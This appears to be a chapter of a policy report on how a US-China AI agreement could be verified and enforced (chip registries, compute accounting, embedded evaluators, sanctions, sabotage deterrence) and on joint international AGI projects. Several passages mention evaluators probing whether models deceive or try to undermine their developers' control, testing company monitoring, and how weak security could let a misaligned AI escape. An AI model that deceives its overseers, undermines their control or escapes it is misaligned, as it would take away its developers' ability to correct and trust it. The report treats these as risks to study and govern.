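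## Verifying and enforcing an agreement

When an auditor finds that an American company has broken a rule, the American government can punish the company. Nobody has that power over both the United States and China, so an agreement between them needs its own ways to detect violations and respond to them.

Inspectors look for different things under each strategy. Relinquishment is the simplest to check, because a forbidden training run needs chips, buildings and electricity, all of which leave physical traces. A company that breaks a waiting period under a pacing agreement may leave only a few entries in its own computer logs. Standardization demands the most of inspectors, who have to know how developers train, test and guard their models.

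| Method | What it can detect | Secrets it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registries and supply-chain records | How many AI chips exist and who has them | The size of a country's AI capacity | Could start now, but older chips are hard to trace |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Large undeclared data centers | Few, since nobody enters the site | In use |
| On-site inspection | Whether declared chips are present and how operators have connected them | Hardware, site layout and perhaps code | Could start almost immediately |
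| Mechanisms built into chips | Where a chip is and what kind of work it does | Few, if the mechanism is secure | Needs more development |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know, including plans | Whatever the person reveals | Ready where the law protects them |
| Intelligence | Hidden projects and false declarations | Whatever spies can steal | In use |
| Embedded evaluators | How a company trains, monitors and uses its models | A great deal, but only to the evaluators | First trials under way |

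### Counting the chips

The easiest place to start verification is at the factories that make AI chips. Most AI chips come from versions of one TSMC manufacturing process that probably only two or three plants support, according to *Article VI*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. Two or three companies dominate the special memory the chips need. Inspectors at the chip plants could record every new chip and track it to its buyer. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for secret data centers, because developers are getting better at splitting one training run across many sites.

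A registry reveals much less about chips that companies sold before it began. If the world had 20 million chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 and inspectors found all but 1% of them, the missing 200,000 would be enough for several large training runs at once. Governments that might want an agreement in 2030 therefore have a reason to start counting chips now. The United States already wants to know whether the chips it exports stay with their buyers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends using export checks to test methods that a treaty could later adopt.

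Governments can look for large data centers without anyone's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists visual and heat signatures, power consumption, customs records and large financial transactions among the signs they could monitor. Several Cold War treaties, including SALT I and START, protected this kind of surveillance by forbidding each side to interfere with it. Uppsala University (2026) suggests that an AI treaty do the same. Agreeing to this would concede little, because both countries will keep watching each other anyway. But satellite images can't show whether a data center is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

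### Finding out what the chips are doing

Inspectors can learn more inside a data center, where they could count chips, check them for tampering and install cameras. These steps need no new technology and could begin almost immediately, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting" as a way to find out what the chips are doing. The data center records what its chips do, inspectors check the records, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden training run.

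A strict limit on the size of training runs is much harder to verify than a loose one, even at a site that inspectors visit every day. A site with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, so the operator would have to account for at least 68% of the site's chip-hours to show that no such run took place. A run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations takes only 0.7 million chip-hours, so the operator would have to account for 99.7%.

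Re-running a sample of the declared work would be a strong check, but it requires a computing center that both countries trust with their secrets. A cruder option is to hinder training by using slow cables between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but very slow links to everything else. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to code. But they designed it for pretraining, and it is probably less effective against reinforcement learning, in which models spend much of their time generating answers, as they do in ordinary use.

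Mechanisms built into chips could reveal less to inspectors. One mechanism would estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to answer signals from servers around the world. A more ambitious design would put a secure processor beside each AI chip to check its memory or control which other chips it connects to. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that one version could be ready and added to existing chips in less than two years, a period that has now passed. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* discusses how to verify that chips only run finished models, and its author knows of no prototype that meets the standards needed. One of those standards is a verified account of more than 95% of the computation, which would still leave the 100,000-chip site with enough unexplained time for about 15 training runs at the draft treaty's limit.

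*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful, concluding that even under pessimistic assumptions, countries could verify agreements about data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published it, describes the ideal as showing that a country follows the rules without exposing its most important secrets. An agreement that starts sooner will expose more secrets, because people will have to do the verification work that machines cannot yet do.

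Uppsala University recommends the opposite order, with continuous monitoring of compute as the main method and on-site inspections as a backstop. In its data on arms control, international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other directly. The recommended order is probably right for a mature treaty, but an early one would need on-site inspections first.

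Countries may also want to test each other's models without handing them over. Some chips have a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved, which could let the owner keep its model secret and the testers keep their questions secret. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this setup soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand a determined government. Better chips would not make the tests themselves more informative.

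### How long compute monitoring stays useful

Large training runs are currently hard to hide. Suppose a developer wants to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, on chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second:

chips needed = 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000

If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site draws about 45 megawatts, as much as some 37,000 American homes. If training became ten times more efficient, the site would need only 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, which many ordinary data centers could match.

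At the rate of progress that Genewein and colleagues reported, algorithms become ten times more efficient about every 25 months. After seven years, 16 chips would be enough, which is the cluster size that the MIRI draft treaty would require everyone to declare. If efficiency improved twice as fast, 16 chips would be enough after three and a half years. Compute monitoring could therefore be useful for several years, but an agreement that relied on it for decades would also need research restrictions like those in that draft.

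The example is already somewhat out of date. Its chips are about as fast as Nvidia's 2022 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. The later B200 is more than twice as fast, so about 14,000 would do the same job. Inspectors can adjust for this by recording computing power rather than the number of chips. The growth of data centers is a bigger problem. A one-gigawatt site with the older chips could finish the run in about four days, so an inspector who visited once a month could easily miss it.

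Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, but a limit of 10²⁶ would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The draft treaty's limit would have covered far more models, but a run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 320 of the older chips for 90 days and less than half a megawatt, so satellites have little chance of detecting it. A limit low enough to restrain today's developers is already too low to verify from outside, so it would require chip registries and inspections.

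Counting chips would still restrain a cheater after training came to require few of them. Someone with a few hundred hidden chips might train a dangerous model but could not run millions of copies of it to automate research. Counting chips therefore protects better against a secret intelligence explosion than against a terrorist, who may need only one copy.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Counting a developer's chips does little to show whether its models are safe. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators with access similar to an employee's can watch a model during training, check whether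 the company's monitors cover every use of it, and see what managers do when something goes wrong.

In October, Anthropic gave this kind of access to six people from METR. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic explained the decision in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wrote that it wants to be accountable to the public but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

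The first major result was METR's heavily redacted November report. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. That may satisfy an American regulator that respects METR, but a Chinese official has no reason to trust an American nonprofit about evidence that an American company has hidden.

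OpenAI chose a more limited arrangement. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, it named four assessors, each with a separate task:

- Apollo Research will place six people at the company for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will search for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. The two have also provisionally agreed on a test of the company's monitoring.
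- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture behavior such as deception. It describes the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Altman had promised employee-level access in September. Many safety researchers think the program falls far short of that promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He praises the choice of organizations, though he thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work. The criticism of the access is fair, because an evaluator who may examine only an agreed training run cannot rule out a problem in another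 one.

Under the publication rules, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The confirmation requirement is a reasonable protection against rumors, and evaluators can still use an employee's tip to decide where to look. But it also lets a company keep a true and important statement out of a report when the evaluators can't access the supporting records.

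### Inspecting a rival's laboratories

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a commentary published by AI Frontiers, proposes "whole-lab inspection", which would give rival governments employee-like access to AI companies. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could question staff, examine equipment, and read internal messages, code and records of what the chips were doing, but could not change anything. Most AI companies already record much of this for their own purposes, so they would mainly have to let the inspectors read it. AI could search the records for possible violations.

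Such inspectors could enforce detailed rules. They could start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether AI was designing its successor without human direction. They could also limit how long agents work alone, or allow further training for medicine but not for AI research. A pacing agreement would need several of these rules, and counting chips cannot verify compliance with any of them.

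The obvious drawback is that each country would see nearly all of the other's trade secrets. According to the commentary, states can steal these secrets anyway, through bribery, hacking or the normal movement of staff between companies. This is a good argument while security is poor, but companies are trying to improve it, partly to keep terrorists from getting their models. As security improves, inspections would reveal more secrets that the other country couldn't have stolen. The leader would also lose more than the follower, which makes it hard to win support for the proposal in Washington.

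Inspectors inside known companies can't find unknown ones, so the commentary relies on chip production records, satellite images and electricity use to find those. Insiders could also report a secret project. If 300 people worked on one and each independently had a 1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance of at least one report within a year would be 95%. If AI took over most of the work and only 30 people knew about the project, the chance would fall to 26%.

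Insiders don't decide independently whether to speak out, because they share the same fears and loyalties. Despite its size, the secret Soviet biological weapons program ran for about 15 years before the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. Whistleblower protections are worth having, but they would reveal more about American projects than Chinese ones. The United States would depend more on spies to check on China, and spies often cannot show their evidence without endangering its source.

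### Sanctions and market exclusion

The mildest response to a violation is for the other parties to stop complying too, but that restarts the race. Sanctions can penalize cheating without ending the agreement, and they have sometimes worked in nuclear diplomacy. The UN began imposing them on Iran in 2006, but Iran accepted serious limits on its nuclear program only after the United States and Europe sharply cut its oil sales in 2012. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006 and kept building more under some of the heaviest sanctions in the world.

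The United States and China would be hard to punish for breaking an agreement. When they raised tariffs on each other in 2025, China restricted exports of rare-earth minerals that American factories needed, and the two governments settled for a truce. Each country's ability to hurt the other badly is some deterrent, but using it would hurt both.

Vetoes are another obstacle, since both countries have one at the UN Security Council. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided this problem with a "snapback" procedure. If a participant complained of a serious violation, the old sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no country could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025. An AI treaty could copy it, although even 30 days is a long time during a fast takeoff.

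Cutting off a violator's supply of chips also takes time to have an effect, so it is a strong penalty in a slow takeoff but a weak one in a fast takeoff. Genewein and colleagues' trends imply that a country's computing power would normally grow about 3.75-fold in a year. If suppliers stopped selling it chips, the country could keep using everything it already owned, but it would have 28% less computing power after three months than it would otherwise have had, and 73% less after a year.

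Market exclusion, which bars a violator's AI products from other countries, works faster because governments can block a service within days. It would frighten a company that needs foreign customers to pay for its data centers. A government that funds its own secret project has much less to fear, and as the two-player example showed, commercial losses may not outweigh the hope of military superiority. Exclusion would also disrupt hospitals and businesses that rely on the banned models.

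Penalties take effect fastest when they require no new decision after the violation. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, operators have to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot adequately verify, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. The commentary compares this to American slaughterhouses, which may not operate unless government inspectors are present. The draft also allows chips that the treaty's council could disable remotely. A country determined to break out of the agreement could still expel the inspectors and try to defeat the remote controls, but everyone would know something was wrong.

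### Deterrence by sabotage

If a country refuses inspections and ignores sanctions, its rivals might attack its AI projects. In early 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that looked like one. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to destroying a data center.

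Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the idea. Their argument has four premises:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate its rivals and perhaps overcome their nuclear deterrents.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise that it would use this power peacefully, so they would treat the project as a threat to their survival.
3. The most plausible route to such power is "intelligence recursion", by which they mean fully autonomous AI research. It is also a plausible way for everyone to lose control of AI.
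4. Rivals can interrupt the project, because data centers are large and exposed, the companies' security is weak, and the chip supply chain is fragile.

MAIM's name resembles that of the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but MAIM relies on stopping an attempt to upset the balance of power before it succeeds, rather than on retaliating afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to agree on a series of escalating responses, discuss which activities would provoke them, and avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like preparations for a breakout. They hope mutual vulnerability would then push states toward inspections.

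Critics doubt that states could monitor each other's AI progress well enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centers are poor guides to progress, because a new algorithm can matter just as much. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost far less than its American competitors. A government might miss a breakthrough, or mistake a rival's new cloud computing service for a bid for superintelligence. A government that spies well enough to measure a rival's progress can also steal the rival's methods and speed up the race.

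Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their transparency proposals would improve visibility. This is true, but states need especially good information to follow a doctrine that calls for attacks. Suppose 1 in 20 large projects is a bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies recognize 90% of these bids but also mistake 5% of harmless projects for bids. Among 1,000 projects, they would correctly identify 45 bids and mistake about 48 harmless projects for bids. If states attacked every project identified as a bid, more than half of the attacks would hit harmless projects.

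There is also no obvious red line. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney write that AI differs from nuclear weapons partly because its red lines are unclear and attackers are hard to identify. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an attack can stop a project even if nobody knows who carried it out. They propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line and add that deterrence can work without a precise one. For example, the United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the threshold.

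The comparison with the power grid is not very reassuring, because everyone notices a blackout, while AI research is being automated gradually and out of sight. Anthropic and Cotra already disagree about whether the company has met its own acceleration threshold, and both know far more than a foreign intelligence agency would. David Abecassis, another critic, fears that AI could go from autonomous research to superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that most forecasts put this at months to years. That would give rivals time to act, but they could also spend it arguing about whether the line had been crossed.

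Escalation is the most dangerous possibility. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND warn that a state might strike too early on bad intelligence. They also doubt that the threat of attack would deter anyone, since a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that states could begin with mild sabotage as a warning, and that a country determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. Mild sabotage does seem less likely than a missile strike to start a war, but the victim may not know whether it is a warning or the start of a larger attack.

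Attacks can also end the monitoring that deterrence depends on. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. After the American strikes of June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer account for its highly enriched uranium. A country whose data center had been bombed might likewise move its remaining chips to secret sites.

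MAIM also conflicts with the other strategies over security. It works only while rivals can break into each other's projects, but the same weaknesses let criminals steal models and could help a misaligned AI escape. Every security improvement at Anthropic or OpenAI also makes sabotage harder.

The threat of sabotage is more plausible as a last resort within an agreement that already has inspectors. Inspectors could see far more of a project than most spies could, which would reduce false alarms. The parties could also agree beforehand that expelling the inspectors is a red line. Unlike the gradual automation of research, an expulsion happens on a particular day and both governments know about it.

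## Co-production: building advanced AI jointly

Under co-production, rival countries would replace their separate AI projects with a single one and share its ownership, major decisions and benefits. Inspections and threats of sabotage, by contrast, are ways for rival countries to coexist while keeping their projects separate.

Other kinds of cooperation lack joint development, shared control, or both. Countries that share safety research still build their own models and decide alone how to use them. A junior partner can do important work on a superpower's project without gaining any lasting control over it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that Britain was the first country to start a concerted atomic bomb program, but then moved its experts into the American Manhattan Project. President Roosevelt promised in 1944 that the collaboration would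 continue after the war, but in 1946 Congress made it illegal to share atomic secrets even with Britain, which had to build its own bomb.

A partner in a co-production project would need a stronger guarantee than a promise, such as a vote that the leading country cannot override or physical control of some of the chips.

### The Baruch Plan

Designs for joint AI projects mostly borrow from three precedents:

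| Precedent | What members would share | What would stay separate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | Control of nuclear materials and plants that could help make bombs | Civilian nuclear power | Never began |
| CERN (1954) | A physics laboratory, its costs and its findings | Military research | Still running |
| Intelsat (1964) | Satellites, revenue and technical information | Ground stations and military satellites | Privatized in 2001 |

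The Baruch Plan grew out of a report that Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants wrote for the State Department in early 1946. They concluded that inspections alone could not keep civilian nuclear programs from producing bombs, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), the authority would also do its own research, because an agency that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognize new threats. It would spread its plants among several countries so that no single country could seize most of them if the arrangement collapsed.

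Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, made it much less attractive to the Soviet Union by adding swift punishment for violators and removing the Security Council veto that could have blocked that punishment. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its nuclear resources at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until later. Zaidi and Dafoe call this order a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned the Soviet secrets and then withdrawn. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order, requiring the destruction of all atomic bombs within three months. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to defeat it.

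A better draft of the Baruch Plan would probably have failed too. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet secrets that Stalin considered vital. The argument over the veto mattered little because, as Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace pointed out at the time, if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war.

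The plan also depended on a mistaken belief that uranium was rare. By the 1950s prospectors had found so much of it that nobody could have controlled every mine. A joint AI project that relied on controlling chips could face a similar problem as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed.

### CERN and Intelsat

Twelve European countries founded CERN to build particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. Members pay according to their national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Those rules make cooperation easy, but a frontier AI project could not follow them, because its models would have military uses whatever its members intended, and publishing the models would make them available to everyone.

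Intelsat is a closer match because satellites were valuable both commercially and strategically. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how it worked. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global satellite network with other countries. COMSAT raised $200 million (about $2 billion in today's money) by selling shares. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements. Members invested capital and paid to use the satellites, and they received a return on their investment and free access to the technical data. COMSAT managed the network and hired other companies to build it.

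Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the network, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The count favored the United States because it included long domestic calls, such as those between Hawaii and the mainland. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. The other members had 39.9%, so they could block such a decision only if more than two-thirds of their votes opposed it. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%, so the Europeans could not block those decisions forever if the other three sided with the United States.

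Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the globe by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and took management away from COMSAT over the next six years. Regional satellites and fiber-optic cables later competed with the network, and its members privatized it in 2001.

The United States could have built Intelsat's satellite network alone. It chose partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, especially in developing countries, and because it did not want the telephone company AT&T to build a monopoly that served only rich countries. Intelsat shows that a country with a large technological lead will sometimes share control when that serves its aims.

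Intelsat's initial bargain may not carry over to AI. Europe accepted a weak position at first partly because everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would give Europe more bargaining power when the members renegotiated. In an intelligence explosion, the American lead could grow, leaving the partners with less bargaining power and the United States with less reason to make concessions.

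### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill adapts this model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The note includes a draft treaty, and he expects many of its details to be wrong.

There are nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The others are the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan is not a founder, because its presence might keep China from joining later. The founders divide the equity like this:

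| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---:|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing, including non-members | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

The project hires one or more existing companies to develop its AI and pays for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but he thinks a large lead justifies the earlier arrival because the project could then slow down or stop at the most dangerous points.

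Members promise not to train models with more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project without its approval. They must also let the project verify that such models cannot automate much of AI research. A non-member country is in good standing if it respects the training limit and does not attack members. It then gets a share of the profits, access to some of the models and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members cut off all AI-related trade with everyone else.

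The training limit is much too high for today's models. Training most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than a tenth of the operations the limit allows, so a company could do frontier work outside the project without exceeding it. The project can change the limit, and would probably have to lower it immediately.

The design also divides physical control, in case the United States tries to take over. Half the data centers are in the United States and half are in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders have access to kill switches. The project encrypts its models and splits the key among the nine countries, so that six must agree to unlock them.

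A method called secret sharing can do this. The project hides the key *k* in a formula with five other random numbers:

*f*(*x*) = *k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Each founder receives the value of *f* at a different point. Any six values are enough to work out *f* and recover *k*, but with suitable arithmetic, five values reveal nothing about *k*. The United States could not unlock a stored model alone, although six of its partners could unlock one without it.

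This protects stored models better than running ones, because a computer normally has to decrypt a model to use it. A government that seized a data center while a model was running might capture a working copy. The kill switches are meant to cover that case. However, in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a copy of the note with his footnotes, MacAskill concedes that the United States plausibly would not accept them. He mentions an alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If ownership matched the equity, the United States would keep most of the project's computing power even if the partners destroyed all their chips.

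### If every partner votes against the United States

Most decisions in MacAskill's design need a simple majority. Major ones need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty leaves out the condition about founders. The difference matters if the United States wants something that every other country opposes:

| Decision | American share of votes | Result |
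|---|---:|---|
| Ordinary | 52% | Passes |
| Major, with the condition about founders | 52%, and one founder of nine | Fails |
| Major, under the draft treaty, if all the equity carries votes | 52% | Fails |
| Major, under the draft treaty, if companies own the 23% | 67.5% | Passes |

The last result comes from a rule that companies may own equity but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American 52% would be slightly more than two-thirds of that. The draft is also unclear about whether non-members can vote with the 10% reserved for countries in good standing. If nobody could vote with that 10% either, the American share of the votes would be 78%.

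Because the project sells the 23% in stages, the United States could have its two-thirds at the start, when members would choose which company to hire and what values to give the AI. Putting the condition about founders into the treaty would solve this problem, because the United States would then need the support of at least five partners.

Even with that correction, the partners can block proposals but can't pass one that the United States opposes, because they have at most 48% of the votes. Enforcing the treaty counts as a major decision, so the United States could veto any penalty for its own violations.

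Much also depends on which decisions count as major. The list includes deploying a model, releasing its files and setting limits on its values, but not using an unreleased model to design the next one, which may be the most dangerous step in an intelligence explosion. The treaty does require a safety policy for AI development with two-thirds support, and the partners could insist that this policy cover internal use. If they didn't, the United States could order the project to automate its own research over the objections of every other member.

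MacAskill's *The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) proposes limiting the partners' say to a small number of major decisions and letting the United States run the project day to day. It argues that influence over those decisions would bring most of the benefits of an international project. This is a reasonable compromise if it covers the right decisions.

### MAGIC and Open Global Investment

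*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban training runs above about 10²⁴ operations everywhere else. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue. The policy paper *Taking control* (2023) makes the same proposal alongside a global cap on compute.

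MAGIC would first try to build provably safe models that are as capable as existing ones. If it succeeded, it would slowly make them more capable, and if it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its first products would be scientific discoveries, such as new medicines, that are easy to share with every member. MAGIC therefore combines co-production with relinquishment. Nobody knows how to prove that a large modern model is safe, so the laboratory might spend years without building anything more capable than existing models.

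The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, instead proposes leaving development to companies and encouraging people and governments around the world to buy shares in them. Each foreign government, including China's, could own perhaps a fifth of a company. The host country would still regulate the company but would promise not to seize it. Placing some data centers abroad would make that promise harder to break.

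| | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the AI? | Companies under contract | One international laboratory | One or more companies |
| Who controls it? | Governments, mainly the American one | Governments that sign a treaty | Shareholders and the host government |
| Can others build frontier AI? | Only with approval | No | Yes, unless governments forbid it |
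| How fast does it go? | Fast, with pauses at dangerous points | Only as fast as it can prove safety | As fast as investors and regulators allow |

Bostrom's model has the advantage of being close to what already exists. Investors around the world can buy shares in Alphabet, Meta and now Anthropic. Courts have long protected shareholders, whereas a new treaty organization would take years to set up and need a lot of public money. Wealthy and powerful people in rival countries would also have a personal reason not to sabotage a company they partly owned.

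But owning shares does not guarantee control. Bostrom suggests that some shares could carry 1,000 votes and others only one. If a company had 900 million ordinary shares and its founders held one million 1,000-vote shares, the founders would have 53% of the votes and about 0.1% of the profits. Foreign investors could become rich without being able to block any of the company's decisions. Open Global Investment shares the benefits widely, but it is only a weak form of co-production unless foreign governments also get real power over the company.

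### Size and speed

A joint project makes sense only if large investments still bring large gains. Parikh makes this a condition of co-production, and adds that no uncooperative country should be far ahead. As a rough calculation, if better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a project that can afford ten times as much compute as equally skilled rivals would be about two years ahead of them, and one with three times as much would be one year ahead.

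These leads shrink if AI speeds up research. If algorithms improved three times as fast, ten times the compute would give a lead of only about eight months. A rival that discovered a much better method could then overtake a larger project, so the ban on outside training becomes more important the faster AI advances. Most of the United States' possible partners would also be trying to catch up with it, so a joint project without it would start well behind.

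Management by committee is another reason to doubt that a joint project would stay ahead. The members of ITER, the international fusion reactor that Hausenloy and colleagues cite as a precedent, signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to start the machine in 2016, but now expect to begin research in 2034. They build many of the parts in their own countries, which benefits local industries but makes the machine hard to assemble. An AI project that had to divide its contracts among members could be delayed in the same way.

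Intelsat moved faster because it awarded contracts on price and quality and had one company manage the work. MacAskill's design copies Intelsat's use of outside contractors and American control of daily business. But even Intelsat took two years to go from an American law to a signed agreement, and an intelligence explosion might be over in that time, so the founders would have to agree before one began. The draft treaty also postpones permanent arrangements until 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever comes first, so in a fast takeoff the provisional voting rules would apply throughout the critical period.

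### Can nine governments keep a secret?

Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the Manhattan Project kept its purpose secret although about 130,000 people worked on it. The example is less reassuring than it seems, because Stalin knew about the bomb even though the public did not. One of his best sources was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission.

Every additional government brings more people who could leak or steal a model. If each government had an independent 5% chance of a serious leak in a year, nine governments would have a 37% chance of at least one. MAGIC would use background checks, an isolated network and prison terms for leaking. Many countries could join the ban on outside training while only a few of their citizens worked on the most advanced models. This would reduce the risk, but members without staff inside would have to rely more on trust.

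However, a joint project's risk of theft should be compared with the risk it would replace. Several companies now hold frontier models, and each is a target. One heavily guarded project backed by nine governments might be less prone to leaks than half a dozen competing companies. But this holds only if the companies stop training such models. If they continue under a generous training limit, the joint project adds another target.

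### One project or several?

The case for a single project is that nobody inside it would have to race, so its managers could pause for months without worrying that a competitor would overtake them. Critics answer that a single project would rely on one set of ideas about safety and create a single point of failure. A reader commenting on MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, calls for institutions that can survive as many simultaneous failures as possible.

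Much of this disagreement depends on whether a single misaligned superintelligence would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If it would, and each project had, say, an independent 10% chance of building one, the risk of catastrophe would be 10% with one project and 41% with five. Having several projects would be safer only if the aligned systems could restrain the misaligned ones, and flaws that all the developers share would weaken that protection.

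Racing also makes each project more dangerous, so a single project seems better for avoiding misalignment. The MAGIC proposal offers a compromise in which fewer than ten laboratories pursue different scientific ideas but coordinate their work.

The risk of concentrated power is a better argument for having several projects. MacAskill and Hadshar think the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, because its AI might give it an overwhelming advantage over every other institution. They therefore want a coalition of democracies in charge of it. In their simple model, each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat. If four leaders had to conspire, the chance that all four would want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

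The model assumes that leaders turn authoritarian independently, although political movements often spread between countries. It also assumes that a conspiracy would need all four leaders. In MacAskill's design, the United States makes ordinary decisions alone, so the 20% figure still applies to those. The protection depends almost entirely on the partners' veto over major decisions and on whether their kill switches work.

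MacAskill has become more hesitant about joint development. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, he gives two reasons: an intelligence explosion driven by software alone may be fairly mild, and companies may solve alignment because their customers demand it. Both would weaken the case for giving one project so much power. Later in 2026, AI research sped up and the Hugging Face attack showed that commercial pressure had not yet made AI agents reliable, which counts somewhat against his optimism.

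### The countries left outside

A coalition of democracies could reassure its members but alarm other countries. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that if those countries expect the project to become a world government, they may steal its models, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb its data centers. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a coalition to a global project, which they doubt the United States would accept. One of their reasons is a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

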